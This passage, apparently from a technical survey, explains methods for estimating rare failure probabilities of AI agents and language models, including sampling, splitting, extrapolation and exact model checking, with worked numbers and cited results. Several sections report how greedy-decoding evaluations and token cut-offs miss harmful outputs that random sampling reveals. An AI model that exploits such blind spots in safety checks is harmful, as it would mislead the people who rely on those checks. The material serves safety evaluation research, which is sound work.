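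Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the inputs. For each of eight input distributions, they selected 256 tokens that the model produced with probability between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>, as estimated from 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was then limited to 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the token, outperformed the other methods, but it often found no such input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton corrected all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

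More recent work fixes the request and studies how the answer varies at random, which is closer to how a randomized agent behaves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. Angell and colleagues then sampled from a version of each model that they had altered to answer harmfully more often. They report that 500 reweighted answers are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10<sup>-4</sup>.

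Much smaller estimates from this method have not been checked in a comparable way, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers and the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answers among them. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, but for the most harmful of 25 rewordings it was 0.28. The first estimate may be far off, but the second is easy to confirm by ordinary sampling. A tiny failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate for the next user's wording.

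Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, more than 300 of them, with probabilities as low as 10<sup>-9</sup>. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. For tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>-7</sup> and 10<sup>-9</sup>, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. Its precision was modest. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, for events with probabilities below 10<sup>-7</sup>, 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average over the events. The events were mostly single tokens in texts of at most 50 tokens, where it is relatively easy to find a training signal that covers every way the event can happen.

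### Importance splitting

*Importance splitting* leaves the agent unchanged and spends more of the effort on runs that have come close to failure. It needs a series of intermediate events L<sub>1</sub>, ..., L<sub>m</sub> that every failing run passes through in order, with L<sub>m</sub> as the failure itself. The failure probability is then a product of larger probabilities:

$$P(L_m) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_m \mid L_{m-1}).$$

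For the stricter records agent without the wrong-address error, the intermediate event is skipping the check. The tester starts 200,000 runs, and the agent skips the check in about 200. From the points those runs have reached, the tester starts 200,000 continuations with new random choices, and the agent dismisses the warning in about 200. The estimate is 0.001 × 0.001, again with a relative error of about 10 percent. This takes 400,000 partial runs instead of 100 million complete ones.

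Splitting fails if the intermediate events do not cover every route to failure. For example, a tester who abandons each run once the agent has checked identity correctly would never see the agent send a file to the wrong address after that check. Copies can also hide a lack of variety, because if all 200,000 continuations descend from three original runs, they reflect only what happened in those three.

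*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to partly written answers. At regular checkpoints, the method groups these answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. Suppose 100 partial answers have weight 0.01 each, and two look suspicious. The method redraws 50 copies from each group and divides the group's weight equally among them. Each of the 50 suspicious copies then has weight 0.0004, and each of the 50 others has weight 0.0196. If five suspicious copies and none of the others end in the event, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

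The estimate is correct on average however one forms the groups, because each group keeps its total weight and the original model writes every continuation. A single estimate can still be useless. In the main experiment, a small model wrote stories, and the probability that a classifier judged a story toxic was about 1.24 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. With random groups, Liu and colleagues got an estimate of zero in 91 percent of the repetitions. Their best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the story and the classifier's score later, gave zero in only 3 percent.

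Even so, the gain over ordinary sampling in that experiment was only a factor of about 2.2, and the spread of the estimates, 2.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, was larger than the probability itself. The reference value came from about a million stories, only 13 of which can have been toxic, so the differences of a few percent between the better methods mean little.

The method does have an advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, and the probability of failure rose to 2.89 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. Using the same kind of grouping, they estimated it at 2.85 × 10<sup>-4</sup> from their existing samples. Two methods that had focused on the original definition, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates of only about 1.2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>.

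*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents another framework, which repeatedly changes existing texts and favours those with a higher score. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, this framework found no examples of events with a probability below about 10<sup>-5</sup>.

### Extrapolating beyond what the sample contains

Some methods estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton split each sample of a language model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part of every sample with the second part of every sample. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples become about 4.3 billion. The estimated probability of a rare token is the share of these artificial activations that produce it.

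This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If separate tests of the stricter records agent give a probability of 0.001 for skipped checks and 0.001 for dismissed warnings, multiplying them gives one in a million. But if the same confusing requests cause both mistakes, the true probability could be as high as 0.001.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The recombined samples gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, though a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu's own method fits a distribution to the activations and applies splitting to it. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and they depend on how well the fitted distribution describes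 the tail. Which method scored better depended on whether the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for such methods, because searching for examples can be infeasible. They give the example of a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash would take too much computation, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that hash.

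A different extrapolation goes from a few tested requests to the many that arrive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate each request's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share S of requests above a high score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

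$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. For example, suppose the riskiest 1 percent of requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 10<sup>-6</sup>, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10<sup>-4</sup>. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks to two-thirds of its size with each further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.017.

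Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about hazardous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was too low in 72 percent of cases. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little computation but leaves out the same answer in other words.

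Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. In a test on 7,725 rewordings, they used 30 percent of the data to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were good, but they extrapolated by a factor of only about two.

The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. The first assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model. The second is hard to check because the line is fitted to those same ten points. Such forecasts are therefore more suitable for deciding what to test next than for use as an upper confidence limit.

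### When an unlimited run may stop

F breach is true of a run as soon as a breach occurs. Until then, it can be decided only if no breach can follow, since even after a thousand harmless steps the next one could be a breach.

With a known model, the simplest stopping point is an *absorbing state*, which the run can never leave, such as d, h or u for the records agent. More generally, a run may enter a closed group of states, where it can reach every state in the group but none outside it. In a finite chain, it will visit all of them again and again with probability 1. The sampler can therefore stop once the run enters the group, and mark the run 1 if any state in the group is a breach and 0 otherwise.

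Without the transition graph, one can still test whether a group of states is closed if one knows a lower bound p<sub>min</sub> on all positive transition probabilities. If the group has an exit, some state in it has an exit of probability at least p<sub>min</sub>. The chance of visiting that state k times without taking the exit is at most (1 − p<sub>min</sub>)<sup>k</sup>. In the records agent's chain, the smallest positive transition probability is 0.0096, so 478 visits to each state reduce this chance to at most 1 percent. If p<sub>min</sub> were one in a million, each state would need about 4.6 million visits. For a language model that samples from its full vocabulary, the smallest token probability is far too small for this test to be practical.

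Budde and colleagues point out that the sampler also has to remember the states it has visited, and that these tests use up part of the permitted chance of error. Their tool instead assumes that each closed group is a single state, as is the case in most benchmark models. This makes it easy to decide when to stop a run, but a run that moves harmlessly back and forth between two states would never end.

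Another option is to cut the runs off after T steps and count the undecided ones separately. The probability of a breach lies between the share of runs that have breached and that share plus the undecided share. For the records agent, 2.2 percent of runs have breached after two steps and 8.7 percent are undecided, so the threshold of 0.03 lies between the bounds. After four steps only about 0.2 percent are undecided, and the upper bound is below 0.03. Bounds estimated from sampled runs would still need a margin for statistical error.

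In *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) choose the cut-off by checking a formula and its negation at the same time. The method needs a way to recognise that a run can no longer fail. Without any knowledge of the model, no number of runs is enough, because a breach may follow a transition too rare to appear in the sample.

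A fixed limit on the length of runs avoids the question only if the deployed agent has the same limit.

### Testing one probability inside another

To check the nested formula P≥0.95 [F P≤0.001 [F breach]], the sampler has to determine whether each run reaches a state where the inner bound holds. It can't determine this from a single run, so it has to start new runs from each state the original run reaches and test the inner formula there.

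For the records agent, the important state is s1, where the probability of a later breach is about 0.00021. Suppose the inner test must have at most a 1 percent chance of rejecting s1 and at most a 1 percent chance of accepting a state with a breach probability of 0.001. The test then needs about 18,800 runs, and it accepts the state if at most nine of them contain a breach.

Errors in the inner test change the share of outer runs that the sampler marks as good. Let x be the true share, α′ the chance of marking a good run as bad, and β′ the chance of marking a bad run as good. The observed share lies between x(1 − α′) and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − β′). These bounds come from a theorem by Younes that Legay and Delahaye cite, although their overview misplaces a bracket in the upper bound.

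The table uses an outer indifference region from 0.93 to 0.97, 5 percent error rates for the outer test, and α′ = β′.

| Inner error | Lowest observed share if x = 0.97 | Highest observed share if x = 0.93 | Outer runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.930 | about 310 |
| 1% | 0.960 | 0.931 | about 620 |
| 2% | 0.951 | 0.931 | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.922 | 0.934 | no number is enough |

With inner error rates of 5 percent, a good agent can look worse than a bad one, and more outer runs do not fix this. The inner error rates must be much smaller than the width of the outer region. They also add up within a run, because one wrong acceptance at any state is enough to mark a bad run as good. If a run passes through ten states, each inner test can have a wrong-acceptance rate of at most β′/10.

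At 1 percent, 620 outer runs with about 18,800 inner runs each add up to more than 11 million inner runs. Each further level of nesting multiplies that total, and Legay and Delahaye note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of nested tests.

If the chain has few states, the sampler can test each state once and reuse the verdict. For the records agent, it could divide the permitted 5 percent error probability into 1 percent for each of s0 and s1 and 3 percent for the outer test. The whole check then takes fewer than 40,000 runs. A wrong verdict on s1 would now affect every outer run, but the 5 percent total already includes the probability of that error.

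The sampler can reuse a verdict only if the run returns to a state that is the same in every relevant respect. Even without reuse, the known methods for nested formulas need the Markov property, because a new run from a state must behave as if it had the original history. For a language-model agent, the state would have to include the whole conversation and everything the agent has changed in its environment. Such states rarely repeat, so the sampler would have to run nearly every inner test separately.

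Removing the nesting often reduces the number of runs needed. The office could label s1 "checked", test P≥0.95 [F checked] from the initial state, and separately test P≤0.001 [F breach] starting from s1. If both hold, the nested formula holds too. The two tests together need only about 19,000 runs.

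## Exact checking of trained neural policies and language models

Rare failures and nested formulas add a lot of computation to sampling but little to exact checking. Exact checking needs the whole chain, though, and a trained neural network does not store its action probabilities in a table. It can compute them for any state, so if the environment is a known MDP, a program can build the chain one state at a time.

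### Building the chain by querying the policy

COOL-MC, a tool first published in 2022, does this for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Gross and Spieker extended it to randomized policies. Their method amounts to the following steps:

1. Start with the initial state of the MDP.
2. Pass the state to the network and read off the probability of each action.
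3. For every action with positive probability, look up in the MDP where it can lead, and add those states to the chain.
4. Calculate the transition probabilities with the formula for the induced chain.
5. Repeat this for every new state until no new ones appear, then hand the chain and the PCTL formula to the model checker Storm.

For the records agent, the program would query the policy in s0 and s1 and get the five-state chain from the first section. It would not need to query the policy in d, h or u because the request is closed in those states.

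The program queries the network without using its internal structure, so the number of layers and neurons affects only how long each query takes. Methods that translate the network itself into equations scale worse, because the equations quickly become too large.

### The most likely action is not the policy

The 2022 version of COOL-MC accepted randomized policies but treated them as always taking their most likely action. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with their full method on three simple games: Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road; Avoidance, in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid; and Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above.

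| Property | Most likely action only | Randomized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

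In three of the four rows, the shortcut gives the same answer in much less time. In Crazy Climber, it gives a collision probability of 0 for a player whose true collision probability is 1.

The result of 1.0 is little evidence of how well the player climbs. Whether a probability is exactly 1 depends only on the graph, so the result would be the same if the policy made its dangerous moves once in a million steps. It means that a collision remains possible from every state the player can reach. A step-bounded formula, like the one for Avoidance, would have shown how soon to expect a collision.

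The records agent shows the same error with numbers that can be checked by hand. Its most likely actions are to check identity in s0 and to deliver in s1. An agent that always took these actions would never reach u or h, and it would check identity again after an expired session. The shortcut therefore gives a breach probability of 0 and a delivery probability of 1, when the true values are 0.0219 and 0.9386. It would also wrongly report that the agent satisfies the outright prohibition P≤0 [F breach].

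The shortcut can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose a badly trained version discloses the file at once with probability 0.40, checks with probability 0.35 and asks again with probability 0.25. Disclosure is the most likely action, so the shortcut gives a breach probability of 1, whereas the true probability is about 0.54.

If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, the shortcut is exact. But a developer who later switches on random sampling has a different agent and has to repeat the check.

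Networks of this kind usually give every action a positive probability. If those probabilities are kept, the chain contains every state that any policy could reach, so building only the reachable states doesn't make the model smaller. In all four rows, the randomized policy's chain had exactly as many states as the whole MDP.

Most of the time goes into building the chain. Storm checked the complete Crazy Climber MDP, without any policy, in 0.4 seconds. The chain for the randomized policy has the same number of states but took 1,313 seconds, about 32 milliseconds per state. Checking the MDP alone gives only the maximum over all policies, which was 1.0 in all four rows.

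### Recent applications and their sizes

Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keeps the action probabilities and applies the method to policies that run as small quantum circuits, where measuring the circuit gives a random action. The tool calculates the probability of each measurement outcome from the circuit's mathematical description instead of estimating it from repeated runs. It can also add hardware noise to the description and rebuild the chain. On Freeway, the quantum policy reached the other side with probability 0.621 and an ordinary neural policy with probability 0.7. Both chains had 496 states because both policies gave every action a positive probability, but building the chain took 84 seconds for the quantum policy and 4 seconds for the neural one.

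Other recent work with COOL-MC has returned to policies that choose one action per state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trains a policy to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a shared budget. The MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The trained policy's chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and took 51 seconds to build and check. Under this policy, at least one bridge fails with probability 0.0355, while the best possible policy would avoid failure altogether. The deterioration rates are invented, so this probability is not a forecast for real bridges.

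The bridge policy was trained with PPO, which normally produces a probability for each action, but the analysis treats the policy as deterministic. The 0.0355 therefore does not apply to an agent that draws its repairs at random from the trained probabilities. Treating the policy as deterministic also explains much of why the chain is smaller than the MDP. Up to 63 combinations of repairs are affordable in a state, and a chain that included all of them would be close to the MDP in size.

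Once the tool can build the chain automatically, researchers can also use it to investigate why a policy fails. Gross altered the bridge policy's input so that it always indicated the last four years of the plan. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. This suggests that the policy had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end of the plan, when later failures no longer count against it.

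A separate study with the same main title, *COOL-MC* (2026), checks a policy for ordering blood platelets, again with one action per state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also checks a policy with one action per state, using an MDP with 717 states that comes from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients.

The chains with reported sizes range from a handful of states to a few tens of thousands, far fewer than the 3.4 billion states of the Bluetooth models. PRISM could compress those models because simple written rules generated them. A neural policy has no such rules, so the tool has to query it separately in every state.

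### Continuous states

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and the program would never finish listing them. According to Gross and Spieker, Bacci and Parker's methods from 2020 and 2022 group these states into finitely many regions and determine what the network can do anywhere within a region. The policy may give an action different probabilities at different points in a region, so the 2022 method uses an *interval MDP*, in which a transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one.

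Suppose the records agent also receives a continuous risk score for each request, and its probability of careless disclosure varies between 0.01 and 0.03 with that score. As before, it asks again with probability 0.08 and checks identity the rest of the time. If all scores form one region, the checker can use only the range of disclosure probabilities, and it computes a breach probability between 0.0110 and 0.0329. This interval contains the threshold of 0.03, so the result does not show whether the agent meets it.

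To fix this, the checker splits the region. If the half with low scores has disclosure probabilities between 0.01 and 0.02, its breach probability is at most 0.0219, so those requests meet the requirement. The other half's breach probability is between 0.0219 and 0.0329, so the checker has to split that half again. Bacci and Parker refine regions repeatedly in this way, using samples to guide the splits.

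Unlike COOL-MC, the method gives a result that covers infinitely many states, but it has to analyse the network's internal equations to find the range of its outputs over a region. Gross and Spieker object that this does not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons. Region methods therefore suit small networks that control physical movement, while COOL-MC suits networks of any size in environments with a limited number of discrete states.

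### Language models as chains of tokens

A language model that writes text is a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far, but the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token continuations.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presented LLMchecker, a tool that builds only the likely part of this chain. The user sets two cut-offs, α and k. At each step, the tool adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches α or it has added k tokens. Suppose the most likely next tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.04. With α = 0.9, the tool keeps the first three, which add up to 0.93. If k is 2, it keeps only the first two, which add up to 0.85. The remaining probability goes to a "rest" state, where the text ends.

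The tool repeats this for every text it has kept, up to a length of L tokens. A separate program then assigns each text a number, such as its similarity to a protected work or a count of words associated with men and women. PCTL formulas can refer to these numbers as they refer to labels.

In one experiment, the models continued the phrase "Lolita, light of my life," and the query was the probability that the text after five tokens was more than 90 percent similar to Nabokov's opening line. In another, they continued "The player won because", and the query was the probability that the text leaned towards male terms at some point within five tokens.

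| Model | Property | α, k | States | Total time | Computed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | opening line | 0.9, 5 | 1,843 | 93 s | 0.06 |
| Gemma-7B | opening line | 0.9, 5 | 1,823 | 139 s | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2B | male terms | 0.8, 15 | 16,913 | 45 min | 0.0020 |
| Llama-2-7B | male terms | 0.8, 15 | 188,108 | 9 h | 0.0003 |
| Mistral-7B | male terms | 0.8, 15 | 255,085 | 13 h | 0.0365 |

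These models are old, but the running times show how quickly the chain grows. The tool took 13 hours to examine only some of the five-token outputs Mistral-7B could produce, and most sentences are longer than five tokens.

### What the cut-offs discard

Storm computes these probabilities exactly, but only for the part of the chain that the tool has kept. If k never takes effect, each step keeps at least the share α of the probability, so L steps keep at least

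$$\alpha^L.$$

For α = 0.9 and five tokens this is 0.59, so the tool may have discarded up to 41 percent of the probability. For α = 0.8 it is 0.33, so up to 67 percent may be missing. The loss can be larger if the tool reaches the limit of k tokens before their combined probability reaches α. If the five most likely tokens had a combined probability of 0.7 at each of the five steps, the tool would discard 83 percent.

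For an "eventually" formula, the computed probability is a lower bound, because a discarded text might also have had the property. Even if k never took effect, the cut-offs guarantee only that the probability of reproducing the opening line is between 0.06 and 0.47 for Gemma-2B and between 0.33 and 0.74 for Gemma-7B. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that the larger model is more likely to copy. It probably is, since a model that has memorised a line gives each word in it a high probability. For the male terms, the bounds establish very little, since the range is 0.0365 to about 0.71 for Mistral-7B and 0.0003 to about 0.67 for Llama-2-7B.

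A lower bound can show that a model violates a requirement of the form "at most", but never that it meets one. The lower bound of 0.0365 for Mistral-7B would be enough to reject a limit of 0.03, but the lower bound of 0.0020 for Gemma-2B would not show that the model meets a limit, because the true value could be higher.

Gross and colleagues also ran a small comparison with Gemma-2B over two tokens. With α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the computed probability from 0.004 to 0.005 and the number of states from 499 to 9,637. The change in probability is small in absolute terms, but the lower limit missed about a fifth of the probability found with the higher one.

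One could easily measure the loss instead of assuming the worst case. The query P=? [F rest] gives the probability that the text leaves the kept part of the chain. Adding this probability to the computed figure gives a valid upper bound, whether or not k took effect. The published results do not include this query.

For the records agent with α = 0.9, the tool would keep only "check identity" in s0, because that action alone reaches 0.90, and only "deliver" in s1. The computed breach probability would be 0, but the probability of reaching the rest state would be 0.137, so the true breach probability could be as high as 0.137. With α = 0.98, the tool would also keep "ask again" and "hand over to a human", and drop only the careless disclosure. The computed breach probability would still be 0, but the probability of reaching the rest state would fall to 0.0219. This upper bound is below 0.03,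 so the agent passes.

In both cases the cut removes the event that the requirement is about. Safety requirements usually concern unlikely actions, and a method that keeps only the likely ones will tend to miss them, so the important number is the probability of the rest state.

Many deployed language models draw only from the most likely tokens and scale those tokens' probabilities up to a total of 1. If the chain uses the same cutoff and scaling, it describes the deployed model exactly. LLMchecker does not scale the probabilities up, so it describes a model that draws from its full vocabulary.

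### Refusals that hide a probability

Evaluations of language models often use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. This has the same weakness as checking only a policy's most likely action. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four models, which refused all of them under greedy decoding. They then built a bounded tree of continuations with LLMchecker's two cut-offs and had another language model judge the text at the end of each branch. The probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two versions of Qwen2.5 and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

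Kapoor and colleagues guarantee that at least α<sup>L</sup> of the probability remains, but state that this guarantee fails when k takes effect. Their later experiments reuse the same bounded process with α = 0.99, k = 2 and a length of eight tokens. The guarantee would be 0.92 if k never took effect, but with only two tokens allowed at each step, k must often take effect. The figures are therefore lower bounds, and the true differences between the models could be larger or smaller. Eight tokens are also only the beginning of an answer, so the judge can at best recognise that the model has started to comply.

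Their tool is faster than LLMchecker because it processes all partial texts of the same length together. The number of rounds of computation then grows with text length, although the number of texts can still double with every token.

### Keeping track of the unexplored part

Two other methods report an interval instead of a single figure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) proves that its chain underestimates the model's true behaviour, and uses each result to derive a certified interval for the true probability. One of its test cases is a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. Although this model has 100 percent accuracy on its test set, the method can measure how often it would break a rule if its output were sampled.

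*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed cut-offs. Its tool keeps a list of unfinished texts with their probabilities. It repeatedly picks the most likely one and gets the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. When a text is complete, a fixed program decides whether it violates the requirement. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds: the probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the texts already found to violate the requirement, and at most that total plus the probability of the texts still unfinished.

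For the records agent, with the environment's outcomes included, the method starts from s0 and always processes the most probable unresolved run next. After it expands four partial runs and classifies the most likely finished ones, breaches account for 0.020 of the probability and unresolved runs for another 0.020, so the breach probability is between 0.020 and 0.040. After eight expansions the bounds are 0.0216 and 0.0245, which confirms that the breach probability is below the limit of 0.03. Plain sampling would have needed about 2,000 runs to confirm this.

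Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer calls to the model to resolve every text above a given probability. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, their tool certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sound sampling-based method did.

Certifying a prompt as safe is harder than certifying it as risky. The tool can show that the probability of a violation exceeds 3 percent by finding violating texts whose probabilities add up to more than 3 percent, but to show that it is at most 3 percent, the tool has to establish that texts making up at least 97 percent of the probability are harmless. This is difficult for long answers because each one is very unlikely. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. If no answer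 were more likely than that, the tool would have to examine more than 36,000 of them. The method is therefore most useful for short outputs, and for finding problems in longer ones.

### Language models as policies

All these methods check the text that follows one prompt, but an agent acts repeatedly in an environment that can itself be random. To check such agents, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, connected language models to COOL-MC. The tool turns each state of the MDP into a prompt, sends it to the language model, and reads the reply as an action. If the reply contains no valid action, the tool can use a default. It then adds the states the action can lead to, as it does for any other policy.

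The prompt describes the task and the current state but none of the earlier steps, so the agent has no memory and the chain stays small. In Frozen Lake, for example, the agent must cross a 4 by 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee. The prompt gives the positions of the agent, the goal and the four holes, and includes the fact that the agent often slips sideways. The agent must reply with one of four directions. In Taxi, the agent must reach a petrol station before running out of fuel. In Stock Market, it buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt.

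Gross and colleagues tested small models that ran on an ordinary computer, and compared them with policies trained for each task.

| Policy | Frozen Lake: falls into a hole | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
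| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The scores illustrate what an exact figure can leave out, but they are not evidence of what current models can do. On Frozen Lake, four of the models did about as badly as an agent that picks its directions at random, which falls into a hole with probability 0.986. Mistral 7B never fell in, but its chain has only four states and ten transitions. An agent that always tries to move up would produce a chain of this size, because it slides back and forth along the top row forever. Such an agent satisfies the safety requirement but never reaches the goal.

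In Taxi, every probability is 0 or 1 because the environment and the agent are both deterministic. DeepSeek-R1 appears to succeed, but two of its replies contained no valid action. The chain has only six states, so the tool's handling of faulty replies may have contributed to the result.

The agents are deterministic because the tool fixes the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. The interface to the models did not provide token probabilities, so the tool could not compute how likely each action was. Fixing the seed makes the check possible, but it removes the randomness that a check of a randomized agent should measure.

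With a fixed seed, the records agent would take the same action every time it visits a given state. With probability 0.90, its action in s0 is "check identity", and it never commits a breach. With probability 0.08, the action is "ask again", and the agent asks forever. With probability 0.02, the action is disclosure, and every request ends in a breach. Checking one seed therefore gives a breach probability of 0 or 1, never 0.0219.

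Averaging over many seeds does not fully fix this. If the choices in the two states are independent, the average breach probability is 0.02, which is too low because it omits the new chance of a mistake each time the real agent returns to s0. The average delivery probability is 0.864 instead of 0.939, because a real agent that asks again usually moves on afterwards.

The checks were also slow. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

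### Letting a language model write the policy

A language model can also write a policy as a much smaller program, which then chooses the actions. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM description of a task and asked them to write all the weights of a small neural network. COOL-MC then built the chain, and Storm checked it. If the network failed, the model received the computed probability and some of the network's decisions, and could correct the weights.

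In all 18 runs on Frozen Lake, Stock Market and a taxi task, the first network already reached the best possible probability, which on Frozen Lake is a 0.822 probability of reaching the goal. The comparison with the older models is unfair because the newer models were given the full description of the environment and could plan for all states at once. The largest MDP had 16,496 states, and all the networks were deterministic.

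The experiments also show why it matters to check whole runs and not just single decisions. One requirement was that a taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states. The language model then corrected the network's decisions using a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of optimal decisions to 98.4 percent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The few remaining mistakes must have been on the taxi's route, whereas most of the earlier ones were in states it never reached. After feedback from Storm, the language model repaired the network in one attempt.

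An exact result also covers only the states that the property involves. Six networks completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked for a third job, four networks completed it with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The check for two jobs ends once the second is done, so it could not cover what the networks did afterwards.

### When exact checking is possible

Exact checking first requires a model of the environment with known probabilities. Games and simulated bridges come with one. For the records agent, someone has to know that sessions expire in 1 percent of deliveries. For an agent that browses the web or writes to customers, nobody can list the possible reactions and their probabilities, so the method cannot be used.

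The agent's choice must also depend only on the modelled state, which can include a limited memory. With three possible outcomes per step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step histories, which is still manageable, but free-text histories are too numerous to manage.

The number of reachable states has to be small because each one requires a query. A small neural network answers within milliseconds. At one second per answer, a language model would need nearly eight hours for a chain the size of the bridge policy's, and a reasoning model would need far longer. Randomness adds to the number of queries, since an agent that might take any action can reach any state.

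Finally, the checker needs the action probabilities, computed with the temperature and token cut-offs that the deployed agent uses. A neural policy for a game outputs them directly. For a language model, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that lead to it.

Developers can design an agent to meet these conditions. The records agent could be given only the current state of the request and required to answer with one of three fixed words. The software could then read the probability of each word from the model and treat any other answer as an invalid reply with a defined consequence. The chain would be as small as the one in the first section, but its action probabilities would come from the model instead of a guess. If the model reasons at length before it chooses a word, however, each action's probability becomes a sum over every line of reasoning it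 could write. That sum has too many terms to compute, so the developers would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated replies.

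## Learning a Markov model from recorded runs and checking it

Developers who can't read an agent's action probabilities directly can record its runs and build a Markov chain from them. They choose a *state abstraction*, which maps each detailed situation in the recordings to one of a few states. They then count the transitions between states, convert the counts into probabilities with margins of error, and give the chain to a model checker. The checking works as before, so the new errors come from the counts and the choice of states.

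### From counts to a range of probabilities

Suppose the office records 1,000 runs of the records agent and sorts every situation into the usual five states. Typical counts would be these.

| From | To | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | s1 | 987 | 0.900 |
| s0 | s0 | 88 | 0.080 |
| s0 | u | 22 | 0.020 |
| s1 | d | 938 | 0.950 |
| s1 | h | 40 | 0.041 |
| s1 | s0 | 9 | 0.009 |

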